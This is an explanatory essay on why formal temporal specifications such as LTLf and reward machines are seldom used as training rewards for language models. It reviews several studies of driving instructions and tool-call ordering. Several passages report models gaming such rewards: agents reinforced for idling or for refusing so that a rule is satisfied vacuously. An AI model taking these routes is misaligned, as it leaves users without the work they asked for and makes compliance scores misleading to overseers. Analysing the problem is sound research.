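# Why formal temporal specifications have rarely been used to train language models

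## What a temporal specification is and how it becomes a reward

A temporal specification is a rule, written in a formal language, about which events must, may or must not happen and in what order. For example, "no refund before verification" becomes a temporal specification when someone writes it in a logic with an exact meaning, so that a program can check whether a record of events obeys it. The best-known such logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which began as a specification language for concurrent programs. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) lists later uses that include verifying hardware and software, monitoring business processes and, more recently, reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for what it does.

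The reinforcement-learning tasks that use temporal specifications are mostly small. In a standard one, from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a simulated agent walks around a grid, picks up coffee and takes it to an office without stepping on the decorations. Large language models also learn by reinforcement, on a far greater scale, and many now work as agents on tasks whose steps must happen in order, such as looking up an account, checking the identity and then paying. Developers have nonetheless rarely trained them on formal temporal rules. Weighing the several possible explanations requires understanding what such a reward consists of.

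### From a conversation to a trace

A customer-service agent built on a language model might have several tools, including one that checks identity and one that pays out refunds. The rules below use three atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at any one step: v, "the agent has just verified the customer's identity"; r, "the agent has just issued a refund"; and c, "the agent has just sent a confirmation". A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, each with the set of propositions true at that step. If the agent verifies, refunds and then confirms, the trace is {v}, {r}, {c}, or v-r-c for short. To keep the example small, exactly one of the three events happens at each step, and the trace omits any conversation in which none of them happens.

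A real conversation consists of text and tool calls, which a labelling function has to turn into a trace. In the grid world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, this function has the form L: S × A × S → 2^P. It takes the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns the subset of the propositions P that are now true (2^P is the set of all such subsets). Alamdari and colleagues adapt this to language models by giving L the whole history of inputs and outputs so far, since a single message may reveal only part of what has happened. They leave open what counts as a step, so one output can be a full reply or a single sentence.

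The labeller is the program or model that computes the labelling function. For r, it can be a few lines of code that look for a successful call to the refund tool. One of Alamdari and colleagues' example customer-service rules is that the agent should greet the customer warmly, and a tool log can't show whether a greeting was warm. The labeller for that rule has to be a classifier or another language model, which will sometimes be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) observes the same of real-world labelling functions in general.

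### Two rules in the logic of finite traces

Classical LTL describes sequences that never end, so it suits an operating system better than a conversation. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines LTLf, the version for sequences that end. Both logics use the same grammar, in which a formula is either an atomic proposition or built from shorter formulas using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (X) and "until" (U). The other operators are abbreviations for combinations of these.

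| Formula | Holds at step i of a finite trace when |
|---|---|
| X φ | there is a next step, and φ holds at it |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step k, at i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at i or at some later step; short for true U φ |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at i and at every later step; short for ¬F ¬φ |
| φ W ψ ("weak until") | φ U ψ holds, or G φ does |

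A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step.

"No refund before verification" is then written ¬r W v, where W stands for "weak until". *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) explains that weak until requires the first formula to stay true either always or until the second becomes true. Ordinary until, ¬r U v, would also require a verification somewhere in the trace, so a conversation in which the customer only wanted a confirmation sent again would break the rule.

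The other rule, "every refund is later confirmed", is G(r → F c). Whenever a refund happens, a confirmation must happen at the same step or later; with one event per step, it must be later. On an infinite trace, nobody could ever catch an agent breaking this rule, because the confirmation might still come. On a finite trace, it must come before the conversation ends. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F c, which on infinite traces means that confirmations keep coming forever, means on finite traces only that the last event is a confirmation. They add that the conditional form, which the refund rule has, keeps an interesting meaning.

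Writing a rule formally also shows what it leaves out. The trace v-r-r-c satisfies G(r → F c) because a single confirmation follows both refunds; a company that wants one confirmation per refund must write a different rule. An agent that never issues a refund satisfies both rules, whatever else it does. This is vacuous satisfaction, meeting a rule only because the situation it governs never arises. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after any low-battery signal. On one trace, the absence of any such signal is enough to guarantee that the robot complies.

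Their charging rule, G(low → X charge), uses "next" (X), so whether a run satisfies it depends on how finely the designer divides the run into steps. Adding one idle step between the signal and the charging makes a compliant run violate the rule. Idle steps don't affect the refund rules, which don't use "next".

### The automaton, state by state

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and then accepts or rejects it. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. We can build the automata for the two refund rules by hand. Checking ¬r W v takes three states: no verification yet, verification done, and rule broken. Checking G(r → F c) takes two: nothing outstanding, and a refund awaiting confirmation. Running both checks side by side gives six combinations. The combination of no verification yet and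 a refund awaiting confirmation never occurs, because a refund before verification breaks the first rule at once. The two combinations in which the first rule is broken can merge, since no later event repairs it, which leaves four states.

| State | What it records | on v | on r | on c | If the trace ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no verification and no refund yet | q1 | q3 | q0 | accept |
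| q1 | verified, nothing outstanding | q1 | q2 | q1 | accept |
| q2 | verified, a refund awaits confirmation | q2 | q2 | q1 | reject |
| q3 | a refund came before verification | q3 | q3 | q3 | reject |

On the trace v-r-c, the automaton starts in q0, moves to q1 at the verification, to q2 at the refund and back to q1 at the confirmation. Because q1 is an accepting state, the trace satisfies both rules. On r-v-c, the first event sends the automaton from q0 to q3, where it stays. This trace contains the same three events and satisfies the second rule, since the confirmation follows the refund, but it fails because the refund comes before the verification. The shorter trace v-r satisfies the first rule but ends in q2 and fails because no confirmation follows the refund.

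These two failures become certain at different times. Alamdari and colleagues give a monitor three possible verdicts at each step: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. The first refund rule is satisfied at the first verification or violated at the first premature refund, and either can happen mid-conversation. The second rule stays undecided and can only be scored when the conversation ends, because a later confirmation can always fulfill it and a later refund can always put it in doubt again.

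Free tools can build the automaton, so nobody needs to do it by hand. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides by Alechina and Logan, lists several of these tools and describes the usual route, which converts the formula to a non-deterministic automaton and then to a deterministic one. The slides also note that in the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but rules as short as the two here produce far smaller automata. Finite memory is a more lasting limit. An automaton can use extra states to check that each of up to five refunds gets its own confirmation, but no finite automaton can do this for an unlimited number of refunds.

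### From automaton to reward machine

An automaton delivers a verdict, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. A reward machine is a finite automaton that pays out rewards as it moves between states. In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues call simple, it consists of five parts, ⟨Q, q0, T, δ, ρ⟩:

- Q is a finite set of states, and q0, one of them, is the state in which the machine starts.
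- T is a finite set of terminal states, separate from Q, in which the machine stops.
- δ: Q × 2^P → Q ∪ T is the transition function. It takes the current state and the set of propositions now true, and gives the next state.
- ρ: Q × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

At each step, the labeller supplies the set σ of true propositions. The machine, in state q, outputs the reward ρ(q, σ) and moves to state δ(q, σ). The general definition differs only in that the machine outputs a reward function over the environment's states and actions instead of a single number.

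The refund automaton doesn't fit this form yet, because its accepting states, q0 and q1, are not terminal. The agent can still go wrong after reaching them, so the automaton needs a signal that the conversation is over. We can add a fourth proposition, "end", which is true at one extra step after the last event. The designer then chooses the rewards. One reasonable choice is −1 for a refund in q0, which sends the automaton to the terminal state q3; +1 for "end" in q0 or q1; 0 for "end" in q2; and 0 for every other transition. The trace v-r-c then gets a total reward of 1, v-r gets 0, and r-v-c gets −1 at its first event.

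The formula determines which traces are good but not how much better they are than bad ones, so these numbers have to be chosen separately. Alechina and Logan set the reward for a violation to −∞, which suits methods that look for a policy guaranteed to comply. It would be useless for training language models, which averages the scores of several attempts, because a single violation would make the average −∞.

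The machine provides memory. Issuing a refund is the same tool call in v-r-c and in r-v-c, but it should lose the agent a point in only one of them. In reinforcement learning, such a reward is called non-Markovian because it depends on the history and not just on the current situation and action. Treating the machine's state as part of the situation removes this dependence, so standard learning algorithms apply again. Some of them also use the machine's structure to learn faster.

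### How language models learn from a score

Reinforcement training of a language model runs in a loop. The trainer draws a prompt, and the model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task. For a mathematics problem, the rollout is the reasoning and the answer; for the refund agent, it is the whole conversation, including tool calls. Each rollout receives a single number as its score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a run of 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million scored rollouts.

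The score usually comes from one of three sources. A reward model is a neural network trained on preference judgements, typically about which of two responses is better. A verifiable reward is the output of a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria in natural language. Another language model checks the response against each criterion in turn, and a formula combines the results. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and rubrics as the extension to tasks where correctness is not simply yes or no. A developer may also combine sources, as DeepSeek did by using program-computed rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general conversation.

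By this classification, a reward machine whose labeller is a program is a verifiable reward. It evaluates the order of events during the rollout, whereas more familiar verifiable rewards, such as answer checks, evaluate the end. The training loop can use it because the loop requires only a numerical reward.

What happens to that number depends on the algorithm. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It has the model produce k rollouts for the same prompt, collects their scores R₁, …, R_k, and gives rollout i the advantage

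Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_k)) / std(R₁, …, R_k),

where std is the standard deviation within the group. The update raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one by one) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping term limits how much a single update can change, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

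Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at the same request, and the reward machine above scores them.

| Trace of the rollout | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| v-r-c | 1 | +0.9 |
| v | 1 | +0.9 |
| v-r | 0 | −0.3 |
| r-v-c | −1 | −1.5 |

Training rightly discourages the premature refund most strongly. But it encourages the agent that checked the customer's identity and then did nothing exactly as much as the one that did the whole job. This is vacuous satisfaction again, and now training reinforces it. A temporal rule of this kind can therefore hardly be the entire reward. It needs either a second reward for solving the customer's problem or an additional rule that a justified refund must eventually happen.

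Only differences within the group count, so if every rollout obeys a rule, or every rollout breaks it, each score equals the mean, each advantage is zero, and the rule provides no training signal. (Implementations such as the one in *MetaRubric* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) When scores vary only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If 15 of 16 rollouts score 1 and the last scores 0, the last receives an advantage of about −3.9 and the others about +0.26 each. This seems useful for a rule that the model breaks only occasionally, provided the sample includes a violation.

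Standard GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so in r-v-c the greeting gets the same −1.5 as the refund call. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that point onwards. In DeepSeek's comparison, this variant did better than the one with a single final score. Its step rewards came from a neural network. A reward machine also assigns rewards at specific points in the sequence, so the penalty for a premature refund would apply only to the tokens up to and including the refund.

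### What a temporal reward requires

The refund agent was an easy case, chosen so that every part of the method would apply. A temporal reward for a language model depends on five things, and each explanation for why such rewards are rare is a claim that at least one of the five is missing.

- The rollout has to divide into steps whose order matters. A refund conversation plainly does. Whether an essay or a piece of advice does is much less clear.
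- There must be propositions, a small and fixed vocabulary of statements that are true or false at each step, and they have to capture what people care about in the task.
- A labeller has to compute those propositions from raw text or tool calls, accurately enough for the score to mean something and cheaply enough to run on millions of rollouts.
- Somebody must know the rule before training starts and be able to write it down. A reward model does without this: people can prefer one response to another without being able to state why.
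- The score must have a use. If the model would learn the right order anyway from a plain check on the outcome, or if a filter could simply block the premature refund when the agent attempts it, then a correct and computable temporal reward may still not be worth building.

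## The few attempts to train language models on temporal specifications

At least two research groups have trained a language model on scores that a program computed from temporal specifications. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) ranked driving instructions by how many traffic rules they obeyed. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) rewarded an agent for calling its tools in the right order. The second paper appeared almost three years after the first and does not cite it.

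Literature reviews in related papers suggest that few other attempts exist. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes how research in control and robotics combined temporal logic with reinforcement learning, from 2014 methods that needed a model of the environment to reward machines from 2018 onward. Elkoussy and Perez's review of temporal logic for language models lists systems that prune unsafe robot plans, verify plans or translate English into formulas, but no earlier training run. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) review logical constraints on models that generate sequences, including language models. Most of the work they cite applies the constraints while a trained model generates its output, and only a few approaches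 apply them during training. These reviews are selective (Elkoussy and Perez omit Yang and colleagues), so they support the claim that such attempts are rare but can't establish how many there are.

Papers that combine language models with temporal logic in some way are easier to find. The specification plays one of four parts in them:

- It scores the model in training, as in the two papers above.
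- It becomes an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ansarifard and colleagues do this with transformers that plan moves on a grid.
- A language model writes it, in the form of a reward machine, and some other system learns from that machine.
- It monitors or restricts a model whose training is over, like the monitors of Alamdari and colleagues.

A specification is a temporal reward like the refund agent's only if it scores the model during training. Two papers use such a reward.

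### Ranking driving instructions with a model checker

Yang and colleagues wanted Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write driving instructions that an autonomous vehicle could follow. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that adjusts a model from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. People normally decide which is better. In their variant, DPO-AF (for "automated feedback"), a program decides:

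1. The model answers a prompt such as "Steps for turn right at traffic light" with a numbered list.
2. A second query asks the model to rephrase the list in a fixed vocabulary of ten propositions about the surroundings, such as "green traffic light" and "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser converts the rephrased list into a controller, a finite automaton with one state per instruction that reads the surroundings and outputs actions.
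4. A program combines the controller with a model of the traffic scene, in which lights change and cars and pedestrians come and go. The model checker NuSMV then tests whether every possible run obeys each of 15 traffic rules in LTL.
5. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one whose controller satisfies more rules becomes the preferred one.

The refund automaton read one conversation at a time. A model checker instead checks every sequence of events possible in the traffic model, and if any sequence breaks a rule, it returns that sequence as a counterexample. The rules therefore apply to what a car would do if it followed the text, and the order of words in the text matters only if it changes the controller.

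The untuned model's answer for a right turn shows what this can find. Its instructions were to watch the light, move forward on green, look left for traffic, then check for pedestrians on the right, and turn if it was safe. That reads like reasonable advice. One of the rules, however, is

G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right),

and NuSMV found a run that violates it. In that run, the road is clear when the controller looks left. Just after it has checked for pedestrians, the light turns red again and a car arrives from the left. The controller never looks left a second time, so it turns into the car's path. Yang and colleagues argue that a person inspecting the instructions would hardly catch this case.

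After training, the language model's answer was to observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if neither was there. This answer satisfies all 15 rules. It puts both checks and the turn under a single condition, so in the traffic model no car can appear between them. On a real road, the two checks would still take time. Whether an answer satisfies the rules therefore depends partly on how it divides the manoeuvre into steps.

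Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 preference pairs. During training, the share of the 15 rules that the model's controllers satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. The share also rose on driving tasks outside the training set. The researchers also ran the controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and checked the recorded runs against the first five rules. The tuned model's controllers obeyed each of the five in a larger share of runs than the untuned model's did.

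This is good evidence that a formal checker can supply a usable training signal. It is weaker evidence about driving, because of both the labelling and the rules. The language model labels its own answers by rephrasing them in the fixed vocabulary. Yang and colleagues note that this rephrasing can introduce mistakes that violate more rules, and they include reducing such mistakes among the aims of training. A higher score can therefore result from safer instructions or merely from wording that translates more cleanly, and the 90% figure does not separate the two.

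The rules are also less temporal than the method allows. Nine of the 15 forbid or require something at a single moment. For example, one forbids going straight without a green light. The other six use "eventually", as in G(pedestrian → F stop), which a car can satisfy by stopping long after it has passed the pedestrian. No rule requires one event to come before another, or requires the car to make the turn that the prompt asked for, so a controller that only ever goes straight or stops could do very well. The tuned model still answered the question, presumably because all the candidate answers were a model's attempts to answer it.

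A left-turn example in the appendix shows the same gap at a smaller scale. The untuned model gave instructions to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. The resulting controller broke one rule, about turning without a green arrow while other cars are near. The tuned model gave instructions to stop if the arrow is not green and turn if it is. These satisfy every rule but omit the wait for oncoming traffic. The omission may be harmless, since a green arrow normally means that oncoming cars face a red light. But the rules mention oncoming cars only for the case in which the arrow is not green, so keeping the wait would not have raised the score.

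### Rewarding the order of tool calls

Elkoussy and Perez avoid the labelling problem by choosing a domain in which labelling takes almost no effort. Their agents work through tools, and a log records each call's name, arguments, result and position, so checking whether the agent called the search tool only requires looking in the log.

The specification language AgentLTL is a first-order version of LTL on finite traces, so its rules can contain variables. For example, a rule can require the agent to eventually write back every file it has read, without anyone listing the files in advance. The program takes the file names from the log and checks the rule once for each. In the refund example, a rule could require a separate confirmation for every refund number, however many refunds there are. No finite automaton can check that rule, but AgentLTL can because it evaluates the formula directly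 on the recorded log without building an automaton.

A procedure is a set of constraints κᵢ with weights wᵢ. If V is the set of constraints that a trace violates, its compliance score is

C = 1 − (sum of the weights in V) / (sum of all weights),

a number between 0 and 1. The weights do not come from the logic. Elkoussy and Perez chose them by sorting constraints into six layers.

| What a constraint in the layer checks | Weight |
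|---|---|
| The agent took the prescribed branch and not the forbidden one | 2 |
| Arguments that the prompt supplies are correct | 1.5 |
| The whole sequence of calls follows the reference order | 4 |
| One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| The number of calls to a tool is right | 3 |
| All arguments are exact, including those computed along the way | 1 |

Suppose a task has one constraint in each layer, for a total weight of 14.5. An agent that makes all the right calls in the wrong order breaks the two ordering constraints, which together weigh 7, and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52. An automaton that only accepts or rejects would give it 0. Elkoussy and Perez call their reward dense because of this partial credit, although each rollout still receives a single number at its end.

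The ordering constraints are predefined predicates that LTLf could also express. "Tool a before tool b" is false unless the agent calls both tools, so an idle agent can't satisfy it as it can the refund rule, ¬r W v.

The tasks are artificial, with tools that have names like tool_a and perform fixed integer arithmetic. Each prompt describes a procedure for using them. In one, the agent calls tool_a on 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result to a running total, adds twice each odd result, and stops once the total reaches a target. With a target of 10, if the first call returns 2 and the second returns 5, the total is 12 and the agent should stop. A Python function carries out each procedure, records the correct sequence of calls as the reference trace, and derives the constraints from that trace, so nobody has to write them by hand.

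For training, Elkoussy and Perez generated 300 short tasks of this kind from 15 templates, most of them needing three to seven calls. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per task. That makes 4,800 rollouts in all, about a thousandth of the number in DeepSeek's run. They updated only small adapter matrices (a technique called LoRA), and the run took about 317 hours on one desktop machine. The reward for each rollout was

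R = 0.5 C + 0.25 Acc + 0.25 R_dist.

Acc is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. R_dist measures closeness to the reference trace as exp(−d), where d is an edit distance that adds 1 for each missing, extra or wrong tool call and 0.5 for each call to the right tool with wrong arguments. For example, a trace with one extra call and one call with wrong arguments has d = 1.5 and R_dist of about 0.22.

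| Test set (number of tasks) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates, new numbers (83) | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Training templates, extra calls added (100) | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Two templates left out of training (39) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Training templates, tools renamed (39) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
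| Full benchmark of longer tasks (360) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

These are large gains for so little training, and they carry over to unfamiliar templates and tool names. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untuned model had been cycling through its tools without making progress, repeatedly breaking ordering constraints, and part of the rise in compliance came from ending this cycling. The rise in compliance on the shorter test sets is more convincing, because the number of calls barely changed there.

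Training did not help on every template. Accuracy stayed at 0% on the one that combines nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward offers no gradient when the model can't produce even a partial trace, which is the problem of identical scores within a GRPO group. On a simpler nested-loop template, correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez describe the earlier successes as nearly vacuous, because the untuned model produced very short traces that happened to satisfy permissive constraints. This doesn't fit well with the untuned model's results on that template, which were mostly correct and had an average compliance of 0.956.

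### Which part of the reward did the work

The experiment's main result is that training on a temporal specification improves both accuracy and compliance. But the compliance score made up only half of the reward, and Elkoussy and Perez do not report an ablation, a second training run without that score, in the main text or the appendices. Such a run is the usual way to measure what the score contributed. All three reward terms rose together during training, which they take as evidence that the model was not gaming the constraints. The terms would also have risen together if any one of them had driven the learning by itself.

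The terms would be hard to separate even in principle, because the constraints come from the same reference trace that R_dist measures closeness to. Three quarters of the reward therefore measures resemblance to a single solution, in two different ways. An edit distance, which uses no formal logic, might have had much the same effect.

A reward that checked only the final answer might also have trained the model to some extent. The untuned model solved 4.8% of the tasks built from the training templates. If every rollout had that chance of success, a little over half of all groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer and so provide a training signal. The real share must be lower, because the successes cluster on the easier templates, but it would not be zero. AgentLTL shows that a GRPO reward can include a temporal specification and still work, but it leaves open whether the specification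 is worth including.

Deriving the constraints from one reference trace can also enforce an order that doesn't matter. A task that applies the same tool to every item in a list has the same answer whichever item comes first, but the constraints require the order in the reference trace. This may explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the untrained models that Elkoussy and Perez tested, gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence. They attribute many ordering violations to shortcuts, such as issuing calls in parallel that the procedure lists one after another. Some of those shortcuts must be harmless when the tools only do arithmetic. Issuing a refund before verification can do harm, and a rule about it has to come from someone who knows why the order matters. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that domain experts would have to write the constraints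 in deployment.

The small size of the trained model also matters. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about a hundred times larger, answered 98.9% of the benchmark tasks correctly with no special training. A model like that has almost no room to improve its accuracy on the benchmark, although its compliance score of 0.909 could still rise. Elkoussy and Perez list the single base model and the synthetic tools among their limitations and leave open whether the reward would still work at larger scale.

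### The same rules as a gate on tool calls

Elkoussy and Perez also used their constraints without training, to block calls that would violate them. This works only for constraints whose violation is certain before the run ends, such as the rule against refunds before verification. In the milder setting, the program blocks a violating call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. The stricter setting ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

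| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Compliance, block and warn | Accuracy, no blocking | Accuracy, block and warn | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
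| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance in five of the seven models. Accuracy fell in five, and the average rose by about two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained so much. Elkoussy and Perez's results therefore don't support their conclusion that this setting helps most models on accuracy as well as compliance. Under the strict setting, accuracy fell in all seven.

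The models retried a blocked call in at most about 4% of cases, depending on the type of constraint. Accuracy probably fell because the gate also blocked calls that were out of the reference order but would have led to the right answer. Elkoussy and Perez say they do not yet have a principled account of when blocking helps and when it hurts.

In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez wrote a rule for agents that answer questions about software repositories: every file path, function or identifier named in the final answer must have appeared in a file that the agent read. A refusal contains no such names, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. When Elkoussy and Perez instructed the models to answer only from what they had read, a larger share of answers satisfied the rule, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals. With that instruction, refusals made up 91.7% of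 the rule-abiding runs of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 71.4% of those of Gemma-4-31B. They did not train on this rule, but if it had been the only reward, GRPO would have reinforced refusing, just as it reinforced the refund agent that verified the customer and then did nothing.

### Temporal rules as a loss term

Ansarifard and colleagues turn LTLf formulas into a differentiable loss, which, unlike a reward, gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. They built the loss for Decision Transformers and Trajectory Transformers, which learn to continue recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards much as a language model learns to continue text.

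The difficulty is that an automaton moves in jumps, from one state to another, and a jump has no gradient. Their solution is to soften everything. The model generates sample trajectories in which each token is a vector of probabilities, close to a definite choice but not quite one. A matrix version of the automaton reads these soft tokens and keeps a probability for each of its states. At the end, it gives the probability that the trajectory satisfies the formula φ. Averaging over the samples yields an estimate P̂, and the training loss is

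L = α · (−log P̂) + (1 − α) · L_D,

where L_D is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the recorded data and α sets the weight of the rule.

Ansarifard and colleagues tested this on a small grid with bombs and goals, using the rule "never step on a bomb", alone or combined with "eventually reach a goal". Without the extra term, the Decision Transformer hit a bomb every time. Weights up to α = 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6, it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, which satisfies the first rule but is useless. At 0.8, it avoided every bomb and always reached a goal. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less, satisfying the combined rule in 4.7% of runs, up from 1.8%. Ansarifard and colleagues do not explain why the two architectures differed.

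Neither of these is a language model, though the techniques are similar. For text, Ansarifard and colleagues cite a 2023 loss by Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck as one of the few methods that apply logical constraints during training. They add that existing methods for text assume formulas about the generated tokens. That works for a rule about words, but an agent's rules are usually about events. Whether the refund agent has verified a customer depends on what an outside database returns, and gradients can't pass through a database. For such rules, a reward computed afterward is the more natural choice, which may be why Elkoussy and Perez used one.

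### Language models as authors of reward machines

In another group of papers, the language model supplies the temporal reward and a different system learns from it. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o receives a task description and an image of the environment. It writes a reward machine, Python code for the labeller and a short instruction for each of the machine's states. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can correct it. The learners are conventional reinforcement-learning agents. One had to mine a diamond in a world modelled on Minecraft, which requires collecting wood, stone and iron first. It consistently completed the whole sequence with the generated machine, while the same algorithm made minimal progress without the machine.

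In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably a language model writes such machines. They gave Gemma-4-31B each of twelve tasks ten times. One task was to visit all six objects on a grid, always taking red ones before blue ones and blue ones before green. In 114 of the 120 attempts, the model's machine treated every trace exactly as the expert-written one did, and the other six machines were malformed. When the researchers also supplied the propositions, all 120 were right. But they trained the agents in the main experiments on the expert-written machines, so no test combined generating a machine with training an agent on it.

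*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses reward machines written by people and concentrates on the labeller, a neural network that learns from a small set of labelled trajectories to recognise propositions such as "the red box is lifted". Language models appear only in a side demonstration, in which ChatGPT-4o and o3 translate English descriptions of rewards into reward machines.

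These results bear on two of the five requirements for a temporal reward: writing the automaton and labelling which propositions are true. Writing the automaton now looks like a minor obstacle, at least where someone can state the rule in plain English and the vocabulary is small. Labelling is harder. Parac, Ardon and colleagues label camera images with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Because the model makes mistakes, they keep a probability for each state the automaton might be in, so that one wrong label does less damage. This worked about as well as perfect labels on eleven of their twelve tasks. The exception was a robot task that depended on recognising when a drawer and a window were closed, which the model did least reliably. The trained robot succeeded in 53% of attempts at that task, compared with 97% with perfect labels.

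## Whether open-ended text offers propositions to reason about

Elkoussy and Perez could read both the steps and the propositions off a tool log. Most of what language models write, such as advice, explanations and essays, comes with no log. One explanation for the rarity of temporal rewards is therefore that ordinary text gives an automaton nothing to read. As an argument, it has four premises:

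1. A temporal rule can score a rollout only if the rollout is a sequence of steps, with each proposition true or false at every step.
2. Free text has no natural steps.
3. The qualities people care about in free text, such as warmth or honesty, are not simply true or false.
4. A labeller that imposes steps and truth values anyway makes too many mistakes for the score to be useful.

The first premise follows from the definition of LTLf. The other three are claims about text and labellers, and the evidence for them is mixed.

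### What counts as a step

Free text does have steps, which can be tokens, sentences or conversation turns. But a rule can hold at one of these levels and fail at another.

Suppose a user asks for help with a headache and the model replies, "You can take ibuprofen, but check with your doctor first if you have kidney disease." Let a be "the model has just recommended a drug" and w be "the model has just given the warning for that drug". The rule "no recommendation before the warning" is then ¬a W w, which has the same form as the refund rule.

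| Unit of a step | Trace of the reply | Verdict on ¬a W w |
|---|---|---|
| Token | fifteen to twenty steps, mostly empty; a at "ibuprofen", w at "disease" | violated |
| Sentence | one step, {a, w} | satisfied |
| Turn | one step, {a, w} | satisfied |
| Tool call | no steps, because the model called no tool | nothing to check |

At the sentence level the rule holds, because weak until forbids a recommendation only at steps before the warning, and the warning is in the first step. The token-level verdict looks too strict, since most people would accept the advice. The turn-level verdict is too lenient, because a reply that recommends the drug in its first paragraph and mentions kidneys in its tenth would produce the same trace. The order of the words also differs from the order of the actions they advise, which is doctor first and ibuprofen second. Yang and colleagues scored the order of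 actions when they turned driving instructions into a controller.

A designer can divide free text into steps and defend the choice of unit, perhaps sentences for written advice and turns for dialogue. But whether the text satisfies a specification then depends partly on that choice. Tool calls don't require this choice because the software that runs them has already fixed where each one begins and ends.

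### Crisp, graded and contested propositions

"The response contains an apology" is a crisp proposition that readers will rarely disagree about. Warmth is a matter of degree, so giving "the response is warm" a truth value requires a cut-off, and replies near the cut-off will get nearly arbitrary labels. Readers may also disagree about whether a response is misleading, because that depends on what the reader already believes and on whether an omission matters. A developer can set the cut-off for warmth by convention, but a convention about what misleads people is harder to defend because the people who disagree with it may be right.

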